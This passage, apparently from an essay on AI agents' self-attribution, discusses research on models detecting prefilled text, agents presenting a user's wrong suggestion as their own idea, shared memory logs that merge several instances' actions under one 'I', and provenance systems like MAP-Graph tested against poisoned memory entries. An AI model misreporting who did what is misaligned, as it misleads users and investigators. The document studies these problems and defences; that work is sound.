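Models process their own text differently from text written by others. G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each was most confident in its predictions when it read its own text. In a separate comparison, Llama's confidence increased when text carried the assistant label and, independently, when Llama had written the text. The authorship effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and in Llama before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the model's verdicts about prefills did not depend on the internal measure of surprise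 that G. and Lindsey linked to this confidence. A model may therefore respond differently to its own text without using that difference when asked who wrote it.

### What more recent models notice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected trivial choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which a model always gave the same answer. They put an argument for the opposite choice into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had come from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never attributed unaltered text to somebody else. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning.

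The models relied on clues that have little to do with remembering. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it, while imitating their own style made them less likely to. In records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini claimed successful work as their own more readily than failures. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

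Wang and colleagues also replaced individual assistant turns in ordinary conversations, which removed many of these clues. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models they tested. Given one original and one replaced turn, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. But models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that a turn was not theirs, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever did. An agent that could detect text it didn't write if asked may therefore still rely on that text when nobody asks.

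Other researchers have followed up a related experiment by Lindsey, in which models report concepts inserted into their internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduces the effect in open-weight Qwen and Llama models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether the effect involves awareness of an internal state or only sensitivity to something irregular. The same question applies to supplied answers, because a model could notice that "bread" is an odd reply without any access to where the word came from.

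### A user's suggestion becomes the agent's idea

An agent can claim someone else's idea even when every message has the right label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *XYEval*, a study of how agents handle bad advice. They took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. Five models performed worse in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67 to 36 per cent.

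In the agents' records, the researchers noticed that agents sometimes presented the user's suggestion as their own. In one programming task, the user blamed a login form for failing to clean up the usernames people typed. The agent later wrote, "initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In another task, the agent called the user's proposal its "gut feeling".

Wu and colleagues measured this by having a language model extract statements that the agents attributed to themselves or to someone else, and judge which of them took up or discussed the misleading suggestion. They did the same for agents given the tasks without the suggestion, since an agent might have the same wrong idea independently. In both models for which the study reports the rate, agents that had received the suggestion presented the idea as their own more than twice as often as agents that hadn't.

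This is limited evidence of misattribution. The study relies on a language model's judgments and reports no check of them against human ones. The generated suggestions for these tasks also began with "I think", so an agent that wrote "I think" might have been copying the user's phrasing. And an agent that accepted the suggestion may be right that it *thought* the form was to blame, but mistaken about where the thought came from. In terms of the distinction Salje draws in Larry's case, the agent entertained the thought but the user was its author.

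The role labels can then make the mistake permanent. The user's message is still correctly labelled, but the agent's phrase "my initial thought" is now in a message correctly labelled as the assistant's. If the application later shortens the conversation and drops the user's message, the remaining label will make it look as if the idea was the agent's.

### Does a role-based claim identify anyone?

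Suppose the new model says on Tuesday, "I dropped the staging table", because Monday's command appears in an assistant message. It may have reasoned that the assistant wrote the command and that it is the assistant. In that case, its claim rests explicitly on identifying itself as the assistant, like the claim of the woman who concludes from her diary that she took the cat to the vet.

In a model with a self-index, there may be no such step. The mark is part of how the model represents the message, and it influences the model's predictions before anyone asks who wrote the message. This resembles Shoemaker's observation that people don't work out which of the actions they remember are their own. The results from Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning are better evidence that the step is absent than those from most other models in the table, which produced reasoning before answering and could have inferred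 the author from the label.

Even without any such reasoning, a claim can depend on the model's assumption that the text in this role is its own. This would be a background presupposition in Coliva and Wright's sense. If the new model learns that another model wrote Monday's messages, it loses its reason to say that it dropped the table. But the command and the database's reply still show that something dropped the table, as long as nobody invented the exchange. By Pryor's test, the claim is therefore as open to misidentification as one based on a stored note.

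Claims about intention work differently. After Lindsey added the bread pattern, a model that said "I meant to say that" was expressing an illusion of the kind Evans described, not mistaking someone else's intention for its own. The pattern gave it no reason to think anybody had meant to say "bread" in reply to the sentence. If the model also said "I wrote that word", it would be misidentifying the author, because somebody else did supply the word.

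Someone could defend the immunity of role-based claims by taking "I" to refer to the assistant as a character in the conversation. The assistant would then have said whatever a prefill contains, just as Hamlet says his lines no matter who wrote them. Li and colleagues come close to this view when they define a functional self as the ability to distinguish information that belongs to one's own role from information that comes from elsewhere. If "I" refers to the character, the new model's claim about the staging table is true, and no prefill could make such a claim false.

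But this makes the claim less useful. A user who asks who dropped the table may want to know which system made the decision, whether it would do so again, and whether someone tampered with the conversation. The claim also leaves open whether the model intended or produced the words, which Lindsey, and Wang and colleagues, tested.

If "I" refers to the model or the instance, a role-based claim has at most de facto immunity. That immunity lasts only as long as the application puts only that model's or instance's own output under the assistant's label. The software that runs the model is well placed to enforce this, because it handles generated and supplied tokens separately. It could record, for each part of an assistant message, whether a model generated it and, if so, which model and in which session. To help the agent, this record would have to reach the context in a form that the application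 could not alter, because otherwise whoever supplied the text could supply a false record with it.

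## A log shared by many instances of one model

An agent's own turns contain someone else's text only if a person or an application puts it there. When many instances of one model share a log, most of what each instance reads was written by the others, as the developer intends.

Sessions on Anthropic's hosted service can share a log. When a developer starts a session, they can attach up to eight memory stores, each a directory of text files. The service adds each directory's name, location and description to the agent's standing instructions. If the developer attaches one store to twelve sessions, the service keeps the files in sync, so all twelve can read what any of them writes. The sessions can run at the same time or one after another, and the store can remain after they have all ended.

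Whether these files form a first-person log depends on what the developer asks the agents to write. OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model as a personal assistant, asks for something close to a diary. Under its *AGENTS.md template*, a set of standing instructions, the agent puts raw notes in a new file each day and lasting facts and decisions in a separate file. After making a mistake, it should "document it so you do not repeat it". The template uses "you" for both the session that makes the mistake and the one that has to avoid it. An older version was more explicit: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

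In Claude Code, sessions can share notes without anyone arranging it. Programmers often keep several working copies of one code repository so they can make different changes at once. Claude Code stores a single directory of the model's notes for all the linked copies on a machine. Every session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever is less.

Carlini describes a much larger case in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no context. Carlini told the instances to keep detailed progress files and update them frequently. An instance that got stuck on a bug would often keep a running list of failed approaches. An instance claimed a task by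 writing a small file in a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another.

### Style and the word "I"

Suppose the database company now runs twelve instances of one model, and the instances share a notes file. One instance finds the unsigned line "I dropped the staging table at 14:02" and needs to determine whether it wrote the line.

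If twelve people kept the file, their handwriting or favourite phrases might help. But the twelve instances have the same weights, so the probability that an instance writes a given sentence depends only on its context and on the settings the software uses to choose tokens. Suppose instance A wrote *a* entries and instance B wrote *b*. Let *p* be the probability that an entry by A would have this exact wording, and *q* the probability that an entry by B would. Then:

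chance that A wrote it ÷ chance that B wrote it = (*a* ÷ *b*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)

If A and B had the same context and settings, *p* equals *q*, and the wording gives no reason to think that one of them was the writer rather than the other. Differences in wording also don't show that there were two writers, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so one instance can phrase the same thing in several ways.

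In practice, the instances have different contexts, which can help identify which one wrote an entry. An instance that spent the morning on invoices is more likely to have written an entry about invoices. But this evidence comes from the work each instance was doing, and an instance that switched to another task would soon write like any other instance doing that task.

G. and Lindsey found that models predict their own text more confidently than text from other models. This signal might help to separate Claude's entries from another model's, but it wouldn't separate one Claude instance's entries from another's. The reader's confidence depends only on the text and the reader's own context, so the same line would produce the same confidence whichever of the twelve instances had written it.

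The word "I" is no more useful, because every instance uses it. Adding a description of the writer to each entry wouldn't help either. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes an "identifiability" score for agents. A tester starts several instances from the same prompt, asks each of them who it is, and finds the largest share whose answers match a single expected description. If all twelve instances answer "I am the database assistant", the score is 12/12. If each gives a different name and only one name matches the expected description, the score is 1/12. Perrier and Bennett take a high score to show that the prompt reliably produces a recognisable agent, but it also means that self-descriptions can't show which instance wrote an entry.

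An instance has one good way to check. Its context contains the commands it ran, so it can look there for the one that dropped the table and the one that wrote the log entry. But compaction may have replaced that part of the context with a summary, and a new session never had it. The calculations below are for instances that can't make this check.

### How likely is the reader to be the author?

Suppose each of the twelve instances wrote 50 entries about its own actions, and each of the 600 entries is equally likely to be retrieved. The chance that a retrieved entry is the reader's own is then 50/600, or 8.3 per cent. Each of the other eleven instances is just as likely to have written it, so the reader can't make even the claim in Shoemaker's comparison, that it is more likely to be the author than any other given instance. If the reader says "I did this" each time it retrieves an entry,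 it will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

Now suppose the reader wrote 100 entries and the other eleven instances wrote 20 each, for a total of 320. The chance that the reader wrote a given entry is 100/320, or 31 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for any other single instance. Shoemaker's comparison holds easily, but "I did this" would still be false for more than two-thirds of the entries.

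If the reader wrote *a* entries and each of *n* other instances wrote *b*, the chance that the reader is the author of a given entry is *a* ÷ (*a* + *nb*). The reader is more likely to be the author than any other single instance if *a* is greater than *b*, but "I did this" is more likely true than false only if *a* is greater than *nb*. When eleven others have written 20 entries each, the reader needs 21 entries to be the most likely author, and 221 before it should believe that it acted.

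At the start of a session, an instance has written nothing in the log, so it cannot have written any entry it finds there. If the nearly 2,000 sessions in Carlini's project had all written equally often, each would have written about 0.05 per cent of the entries, all of them after it first opened the files.

Shoemaker's other principle is that people are presumed to have done what they quasi-remember unless there is evidence of branching. An instance that knows it shares the log has such evidence about every entry. But if the developer's instructions call the directory "your notes" and mention no other writers, the instance has no evidence of branching. The presumption would then allow it to claim all 600 entries, and it would be wrong about at least 550 of them.

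Real retrieval isn't random, which can change the figures a great deal. Suppose that in the log of 600 entries, the reader mentioned invoices in 25 of its own, and each of the other eleven instances mentioned them in one. A search for "invoices" finds 36 entries, of which the reader wrote 69 per cent. An instance that mostly looks up its own area of work may therefore be right to think it probably wrote what it finds.

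But agents also search for what they don't already know. An instance with its own recent work still in context has little reason to look it up, so its searches may mostly return what others did. A new session that starts by reading the latest entry will usually be reading one its predecessor wrote. In Claude Code, the lines at the top of the notes file matter most because every session loads them. If a session wrote hundreds of lines further down, those lines don't count in the calculation.

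If a log entry is dated before an instance's session began, that instance can't have written it. But the instance needs to know when its session began, and Carlini points out that Claude can't tell the time by itself.

Knowing which instance wrote a note also doesn't always settle whether the reader did the same thing. When Carlini's instances tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. An instance that reads "I fixed the bug" in another's note could truthfully say the same about itself. It would be wrong only if it meant that its own fix was the one still in the code.

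### A summary that joins two instances' actions

Long logs need tidying, and software that tidies them can combine entries from several sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process called dreaming, in which a Claude model reads one memory store together with 1 to 100 session transcripts. The model then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest information. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents combining lessons from different agents as a benefit of this process. OpenClaw also has a process called dreaming, which runs by default and condenses the daily notes into the long-term file.

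Suppose two of the company's twelve instances make these entries on Monday:

- "I ran the migration, 09:10."
- "I restored the backup, 09:40."

A migration changes the structure of a database, and restoring a backup replaces it with an earlier copy. The software that condenses the log combines two short first-person entries about the same database into one sentence: "I ran the migration, then restored the backup."

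Both actions happened, in that order, and each original entry was true of the instance that wrote it, but no single instance did both. The second instance may have known nothing about the migration and wiped it out by accident, yet a user who reads the summary will probably suppose that the agent saw the migration go wrong and undid it. The company's engineers could then spend a day looking for a fault in a migration that had worked, when the problem was that two instances had failed to coordinate.

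This resembles Shoemaker's argument about doing X and then doing Y, where Ben is right that both actions happened but wrong that one person did them. But Ben's quasi-memory matched a state that Anna had been in. If the instance that restored the backup had never read about the migration, the summary matches no state that any instance was in. In that case, the summary as a whole could not count as an accurate quasi-memory in Shoemaker's weak sense, although each half could.

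The case would match Shoemaker's more closely if the second instance had read "I ran the migration" in the log, mistaken it for its own entry, and then restored the backup. Its context would then have contained both actions in the first person, as Anna's state of mind did. A dream that read only this session's transcript could produce the false summary without combining anything, because the instance would already have made the mistake.

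Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, prove a result with the same logical form. They write ◇*p* to mean that *p* is true at some step within a given period. Then:

◇(*p* and *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but ◇*p* and ◇*q* do not imply ◇(*p* and *q*)

If two things are true at the same step, each is true at some step, but the reverse does not follow. Perrier and Bennett show this with a two-step example in which *p* is true only at the first step and *q* only at the second. They apply this to an agent that can correctly state its name, its role and its rules when asked about each separately, although its context never contains all three when it has to make a decision.

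The result applies to the summary if we replace steps with instances. Some instance ran the migration and some instance restored the backup, but it doesn't follow that one instance did both. The summary's use of the same "I" for both verbs depends on this invalid inference.

How often the inference goes wrong depends on how the instances divide their work. If each of the twelve were equally likely to carry out any given step, regardless of who carried out the others, the chance that the same instance did both steps would be 1/12, and the chance that it did all three steps in a three-step summary would be 1/144. In practice, one instance usually carries out several related steps, so the chances are normally better. They are worst when one instance interfered with another's work, which is the kind of event an investigator is likely to care about.

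A better summary would be "One session ran the migration at 09:10, and another restored the backup at 09:40." A developer can give a dream general instructions, including conventions for the new store, and these could include keeping the sessions separate. But a model carries out the instructions, so the developer would still need to check the result.

This check is possible because dreaming leaves the original store unchanged. But if a store is filling up, Anthropic suggests moving the agents to the condensed store and then archiving or deleting the original. Deleting it also deletes the version history that links each change to a session, so an investigator would have to reconstruct Monday's events from the session transcripts, if those still exist. Archiving is safer, but older versions may still disappear after 30 days unless someone has exported them.

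### What "I" might cover

Salje found three things that "the thinker" of a human thought could mean. With a shared log, a further question is how many sessions count as one thinker. Suppose session A ran the migration on Monday and then ended. Session B, which was running at the same time, restored the backup. On Tuesday, session C takes over A's task and a user asks it what happened. Whether C's answer is true depends on what "I" refers to:

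| "I" refers to | "I ran the migration" | "I restored the backup" | "I ran the migration, then restored the backup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session C | False | False | False |
| The chain of sessions A and C | True | False | False |
| All the sessions that share the log | True | True | True |
| The model, wherever it is running | True | True | True |

The last two readings give the same results here but differ in other cases. If the company had switched to a newer model on Monday night, the model that C runs on would have done nothing on Monday, but the group of sessions sharing the log would still have done both things. The model reading also includes sessions that work for other companies and have never had access to this log.

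If "I" means session C, the user can infer a lot from a true claim. C issued the command and received the database's reply, so unless compaction has removed that exchange, C can check what it was trying to do and whether anything looked wrong. If C is still running a faulty procedure, stopping C will stop it. If "I" means the whole chain, the user can't assume any of this, because C may know only what A wrote down.

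When "I" covers the whole group, the user also can't infer that whoever restored the backup knew about the migration, and an investigator can't tell which transcript to read. Counting reports becomes an unreliable way to count actions. If six sessions each report "I checked the backup", there were six checks if "I" means the individual session, but if it means the group, the reports may describe a single check that all six read about in the log.

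If "I" refers to the model, a true claim may not concern the user's own company. "I have deleted a live database by mistake" would be true if any instance had done so for any customer. Denials become almost impossible to justify. Session C can say "I didn't restore the backup" for itself after checking its own commands, but it needs a complete log of what all the sessions did to say so for the group. It would need to know what every other instance had done to say "I have never deleted a live database" for the model.

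The wider readings of "I" protect claims against misidentification. If "I" means the group and only the group's sessions write to the log, every action by any session that writes to the log is the group's action, so a session can't attribute it to the wrong agent. But this immunity is only de facto, because it depends on nobody else writing to the log. On Anthropic's service, developers can put their own text in a store before any session starts and can edit the files directly later. The immunity also doesn't help a user who wants to know which session acted, because the claim no longer identifies the session.

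Some entries are useful only if "I" refers to just the instance that wrote them. Suppose one of Carlini's instances claimed a task with a file that read, "I am working on this." Another instance should take this as a reason to choose a different task. If it took "I" to mean the whole group, including itself, it could just as well conclude that it should work on the claimed task.

### One agent or many?

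An argument for the chain reading can start from Foster (2026), *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, which describes an agent as a lasting system, built around a language model, that pursues goals and accumulates "state, context, and experience". On this view, a single session is only a period of the system's activity, and the system stays the same from one session to the next, as a person does through a night's sleep. It is therefore natural for the system to say on Tuesday that it ran the migration on Monday.

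Foster's account gives less support to the group reading. He expects several agents to coordinate by negotiating with one another, which assumes that they remain separate agents when they work together. He does say that an agent pursues a goal, and all twelve database sessions may have the same one. But a shared goal doesn't show that the sessions are one agent, just as it doesn't show that twelve people in an office are one person.

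The chain reading also has a problem when every session uses the same log. In Carlini's project, each of the 16 instances ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one finished. Each new session began in a fresh container and read the same shared files as all the others. Unless its loop had a special role, such as maintaining the documentation, it knew no more about the previous session in its own loop than about sessions in the other fifteen loops. Nothing it could remember would make the previous session's actions, rather than those of the other sessions, its own. A chain is a good candidate for "I" only if something besides the schedule connects its sessions, such as private notes that each session leaves for the next.

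Another argument for the wider readings comes from how researchers measure identity. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay the same, or nearly the same, at all the times considered. They accept that the result depends on the attributes and length of time chosen, because they don't think one definition will suit every purpose. By this standard, someone could reasonably choose to treat the database sessions as one agent if they all have the same name, role, goals and rules.

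However, this definition measures only similarity. Sessions A and B might match on every listed attribute even though only A ran the migration. Bernard Williams raised the same difficulty about memory claims that fit a single life. The definition can also divide what we would ordinarily call one agent. In Perrier and Bennett's simulated conversations, the agents' self-descriptions drifted from the original prompt over time. If the limit on change were strict enough, an agent late in a long session would no longer count as the agent that began it.

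Perrier and Bennett's tests of memory have a related weakness when sessions share a log. To measure "continuity" within a session, a tester might tell an agent that its assigned ID is 2934 and ask for the number three steps later. They measure "persistence" separately, by restarting the agent and comparing what it says about its identity and plans before and after. Suppose someone adapted the continuity test to a shared log and asked session C, "What did you do at 09:40 on Monday?" If C found B's entry and replied "I restored the backup", the answer would match the log and C would pass. The tester would not learn that C had claimed B's action.

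In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett are more sceptical about the wider readings. They argue that any persistence an agent seems to have depends on how somebody selects, shortens and arranges the earlier text in its context. Decisions can disappear or be reversed if the history is incomplete or someone alters it. In the merged summary, one agent appears to have done both things only because of an edit, and a different edit would have made the same events look like the work of two agents.

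Someone could reply that people also rebuild their memories. This is a fair reply to the claim that stored text can never unify an agent, but it is weaker support for treating a group of instances as one agent. A person's brain may distort the past, but it doesn't usually combine records from several people who were awake at the same time.

The 2026 paper suggests a more specific objection to the group reading. Perrier and Bennett propose two scores for how well an agent keeps its identity. The weaker score is the share of periods in which every part of the identity was active at some step. The stronger is the share in which all the parts were active at the same step, and so could affect the same decision. They apply the scores to a single agent, but the same comparison can also apply to a group.

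Suppose a company has a rule that nobody may restore a backup without checking for recent migrations, and its sessions restore ten backups, each soon after a migration. In all ten cases, some session has the rule in its context and some session knows about the migration, so the group, taken as one agent, has all the information it needs. But the session that restores the backup has both pieces of information in only four cases. In the other six, the group could truthfully say "I knew about the migration, and I restored the backup", but that would sound like a confession of recklessness even though no session was reckless.

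Companies are the best precedent for a group that speaks as one. Perrier and Bennett note in *Position* that corporations have no bodies but get an identity from stable institutions such as the law. A firm can truthfully say "we restored the backup" when only one employee did it, and a customer who has lost data may not care which one. Similarly, a user can hold the database company responsible for what any of its sessions did. But the precedent works partly because firms can keep records of which employee did what, and an investigator can ask for them. If a group of instances says "I" and keeps no such records, an investigator has no comparable way to check which instance acted.

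So an agent can reasonably use "I" for the whole group when the user asks who is responsible. When the user wants to know what happened and why, session C would do better to avoid the word and answer, "An earlier session ran the migration, and a different session restored the backup." That answer is true whatever "I" refers to, but C can give it only if the log, or another record C can consult, distinguishes one session's actions from another's.

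## A scratchpad shared by different agents, with and without author labels

Twelve copies of one model have no personal style to show which of them wrote an entry, but agents with different jobs often leave clues. Suppose the database company assigns a planner, a coder and a tester to a bug that makes some rows fail when the nightly import copies them out of the staging table. The three agents share one scratchpad and may run on different models. The tester tries the import and writes, "I ran the import on 500 rows. 12 failed, all dated before 1970."

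The line is unsigned, but the others can guess that the tester wrote it, because testing is the tester's job. They may be wrong, because coders also run tests. If the tester wrote 40 of the 50 test reports in the scratchpad and the coder wrote 10, any given report has a 20 per cent chance of being the coder's. The planner never runs tests, so it can rule itself out. The division of labour therefore gives some evidence of who wrote a finding, but only until another agent rewrites it.

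| Stage | Text | Who wrote it | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | "I ran the import on 500 rows. 12 failed, all dated before 1970." | Tester | Tester |
| Copied into the plan | "Known problem: rows dated before 1970 fail." | Planner | Tester |
| Summarised | "Found that rows dated before 1970 fail, and changed the date parser." | Summarising software | Tester |
| Reused in a reply to the user | "I found that rows dated before 1970 fail, and I changed the date parser." | Coder | Tester |

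The planner is right to drop the "I", because it didn't run the test. But software that labels each entry with its writer will put the planner's name on the tester's finding. The summary also joins the finding to the coder's repair in a sentence with no subject. When the coder reads the summary, it may correctly recognise the repair as its own work and wrongly claim the finding as well.

Signing the first entry would not have prevented this, because the planner could have left the tester's name out of its copy. To find out what the tester contributed, a reader needs to know who wrote each entry and which earlier entries it came from.

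### How MAP-Graph keeps track of authors

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that keeps both kinds of information. Each entry has an identifier, its text, the agent that owns it, a visibility setting, and references to the sources and earlier entries it is based on. It can also have a trust label and other details. The software builds a graph of each task that links entries and agents. In the import example, a "summarized_from" link would lead from the summary to the planner's note, a "derived_from" link from the note to the tester's report, and a "written_by" link from the report to the tester.

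When an agent writes something, the software automatically adds references to the entries the agent has retrieved and the sources it can see at that step. The agent therefore can't forget to credit anyone, but the list may include entries that had no effect on what it wrote. A search returns up to five entries, so the planner's one-line note might have five parents, only one of which is the tester's report. MAP-Graph never merges entries or overwrites old text, so an investigator can open all five and compare them.

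When an agent searches the store, MAP-Graph removes the entries that this agent may not read. A new entry normally inherits the restrictions of all its parents, so summarising a private entry doesn't make its contents public. The software scores each remaining entry by multiplying *s*, how closely its text matches the query, by *ρ*, a measure of trust in how the entry came about:

score = *s* × *ρ*, where *ρ* = *S* × *I* × *F* × *P* × *V* × *A*, limited to between 0 and 1

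*S* is the lowest trust rating among the original sources. *I* falls if any ancestor is untrusted, private or withdrawn. *F* falls as agents rewrite the material. *P* is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 if not. *V* is a small bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and *A* is the reliability assigned to the agent that wrote the entry.

Suppose the summary of the import bug has *S* = 0.9, *F* = 0.87, *A* = 0.95, and 1 for the other factors. Its trust value is 0.74, and with *s* = 0.8 its score is 0.60. If one of its ancestors came from an untrusted web page, *I* would drop to 0.25 and the score to 0.15. An entry that matched the query half as well but had no such ancestor would score 0.30 and rank above it.

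Before an agent acts, the software also recalculates the trust values of the supporting entries. It requires higher values for riskier actions, with a threshold of 0.30 for giving an answer and 0.85 for a high-risk action. It blocks a high-risk action outright if a supporting entry has an untrusted, private or withdrawn ancestor.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research. Four agents took one turn each in a fixed order. In the software tasks, they were a planner, a coder, a reviewer and an executor. The last agent proposed an action, and the system had to allow it, block it, remove something from it or ask for another check. In some tasks, a source was private, withdrawn or poisoned with planted false or harmful material, and its content might have passed into later entries. The table compares MAP-Graph with three of the seven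 alternatives.

| Memory system | Exactly right decisions | Tasks in which a forbidden action went ahead | Poisoned tasks in which the action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store without provenance | 40.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| Owner, access and trust details on each entry, but no tracing of ancestors | 46.4% | 20.8% | 36.4% |
| Ancestors recorded, but checked only before high-risk actions | 51.1% | 21.2% | 22.2% |
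| MAP-Graph | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

The second system is the closest to a scratchpad with author labels and nothing else. It made somewhat better decisions than the unlabelled store but did worse on the poisoned tasks, where the problem lay in an entry's ancestors. But tracing ancestors does not explain all of MAP-Graph's advantage. Removing the final check before acting cut its share of exactly right decisions to 42.6 per cent. Removing the permission filter raised that share to 78.6 per cent, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden entry then succeeded.

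These figures come from a single run with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on tasks built from templates, and the software cleared the memory after each task. The tests measured whether agents relied on entries they should not have used, but not whether an agent claimed another's entry as its own, so the coder could have passed while taking credit for the tester's finding.

### What other systems leave out

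*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as MAP-Graph, surveys 71 works and finds that most other memory systems keep less of an entry's history. The survey recommends recording which agent wrote each stored item, where the information came from, when, and how the agent changed it. But the memory systems it covers are mainly designed for recall, personalisation or efficiency, and offer limited support for tracing an item's origin. Security tools that observe a run from outside trace more thoroughly, but what they recover doesn't last beyond the session. Neither of the two memory benchmarks in the survey tests whether anyone can trace a stored item to its source.

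Authorship is especially difficult to trace in summaries. Software can find a copied sentence by matching the words, but not a finding that one agent has paraphrased and another has merged with something else. Wang and colleagues list these open problems for systems with several agents: how to record which agent introduced a claim, which one checked or reused it, and which message carried it. Such a record would show that the tester introduced the finding about old dates and that the planner and the coder only reused it.

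The survey also classifies links by their origin. The software that runs an agent can log a link when it forms, the agent can report it, or a person or model can infer it afterwards. An author label is a self-report if the tester signs its own entry, but a logged fact if the software adds the tester's name when it receives the write request. The logged label is a much better basis for a later claim.

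Some questions about authorship can't be settled by any software log. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that an agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. If the planner had suggested trying some old dates, the log would show who ran the test, but it would still be unclear who deserves credit for finding the bug.

Labels are also reliable only if whoever keeps them can be trusted not to change them. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems, and none of the descriptions establishes that the records are protected against later changes. The company that runs the agents might therefore be able to replace one name with another. The survey may have missed systems with better protection, because Wang and colleagues collected works by following citations from 15 starting points. They also rated the works without an independent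 check.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Researchers have tested how well models can tell from the log of a failed run which agent caused the failure and at which step. Who&When, a widely used benchmark for this task, contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts annotated each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

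Later that year, *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) used three analysts that read condensed versions of each log and voted. All three ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had different instructions. Their vote identified the right agent about 68 per cent of the time and the right step 27 to 29 per cent of the time. Random guessing would find the right agent in 12 per cent of the logs from hand-built systems and 29 per cent of those from automatically generated ones.

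*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on Who&When and on TracerTraj, a larger benchmark with automatically produced labels. The paper's model, also called ASCon, is a small model trained on other TracerTraj logs.

| Benchmark | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | 67.4% | 43.5% |
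| TracerTraj | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| TracerTraj | Gemini-3.1-Flash | 62.0% | 23.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

On Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right agent in 58.7 per cent of the logs and the right step in 22.3 per cent, so in at least 36 per cent it must have named the right agent but the wrong step. Naming the right agent is therefore weak evidence that the judge has found what went wrong.

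These logs already record which agent took each step. The judges have trouble deciding which action mattered, and author labels don't provide that information. Many logs contain only what the agents produced, and judges can do better when they also see what each agent received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5 per cent from adding those inputs on another benchmark, TraceElephant. In the import example, the inputs would show that the coder had read about the old dates in a summary before it said it had found the problem.

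Experts also disagree about responsibility. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. The paper concludes that models had scored badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks allowed only one right answer. Models did much better than chance when their rankings of steps were compared with the experts'. But this is a different measure, so it doesn't show how often a model would name the right agent in cases where the experts agree.

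One way to avoid the disagreement is to create failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the error turned success into failure. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors can leave clues to their location. In runs from the two agent systems that record reasoning, a simple classifier that read one step at a time picked the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. In one of these systems, choosing the last step that contained reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time. A high score on such runs wouldn't show that the judge had traced the failure from one agent to another.

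### What a correct label restores

A correct label does settle the narrower question of who ran the test. Suppose the tester is agent 7 and the software marks its report accordingly. In a later session, the tester can reason:

1. Agent 7 ran the test.
2. I am agent 7.
3. So I ran the test.

This method may be very reliable, but it explicitly depends on an identification. If the reader is not agent 7, it still knows that agent 7 ran the test and is wrong only about being agent 7. This is an even clearer case of misidentification than one based on an unsigned line, because the label names the particular agent that Shoemaker's rule requires.

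The tester must also know its own label, which it probably gets from a line in its instructions such as "You are agent 7". A developer might have copied those instructions from another agent and forgotten to change the number, or compaction might have removed the line. Adding another label doesn't solve the problem, because "The agent in session 52 is agent 7" helps only an agent that knows it is in session 52. At some point, the agent has to take some text to be about itself without first matching a name. In Coliva and Wright's terms, it relies on the background presupposition that the software has delivered the instructions to the right agent.

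The software could do the matching instead. MAP-Graph already has the identities of the searching agent and each entry's owner, because its permission check uses both. A developer could extend MAP-Graph to mark each result "you wrote this" or "another agent wrote this", so the tester would no longer need to know its number. The claim would still depend on correctly matching the agent to the entry's author, but the software would do this, and a developer can test the software.

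If the tester read the planner's copy, the label "Another agent wrote this" would be true, but the tester might then wrongly deny having run the test. To prevent this, the software would have to follow the copy's links back to the tester's report. If the planner had retrieved four other entries at the same time, the software would also have to work out which of the five the finding came from.

### Two copies with one label

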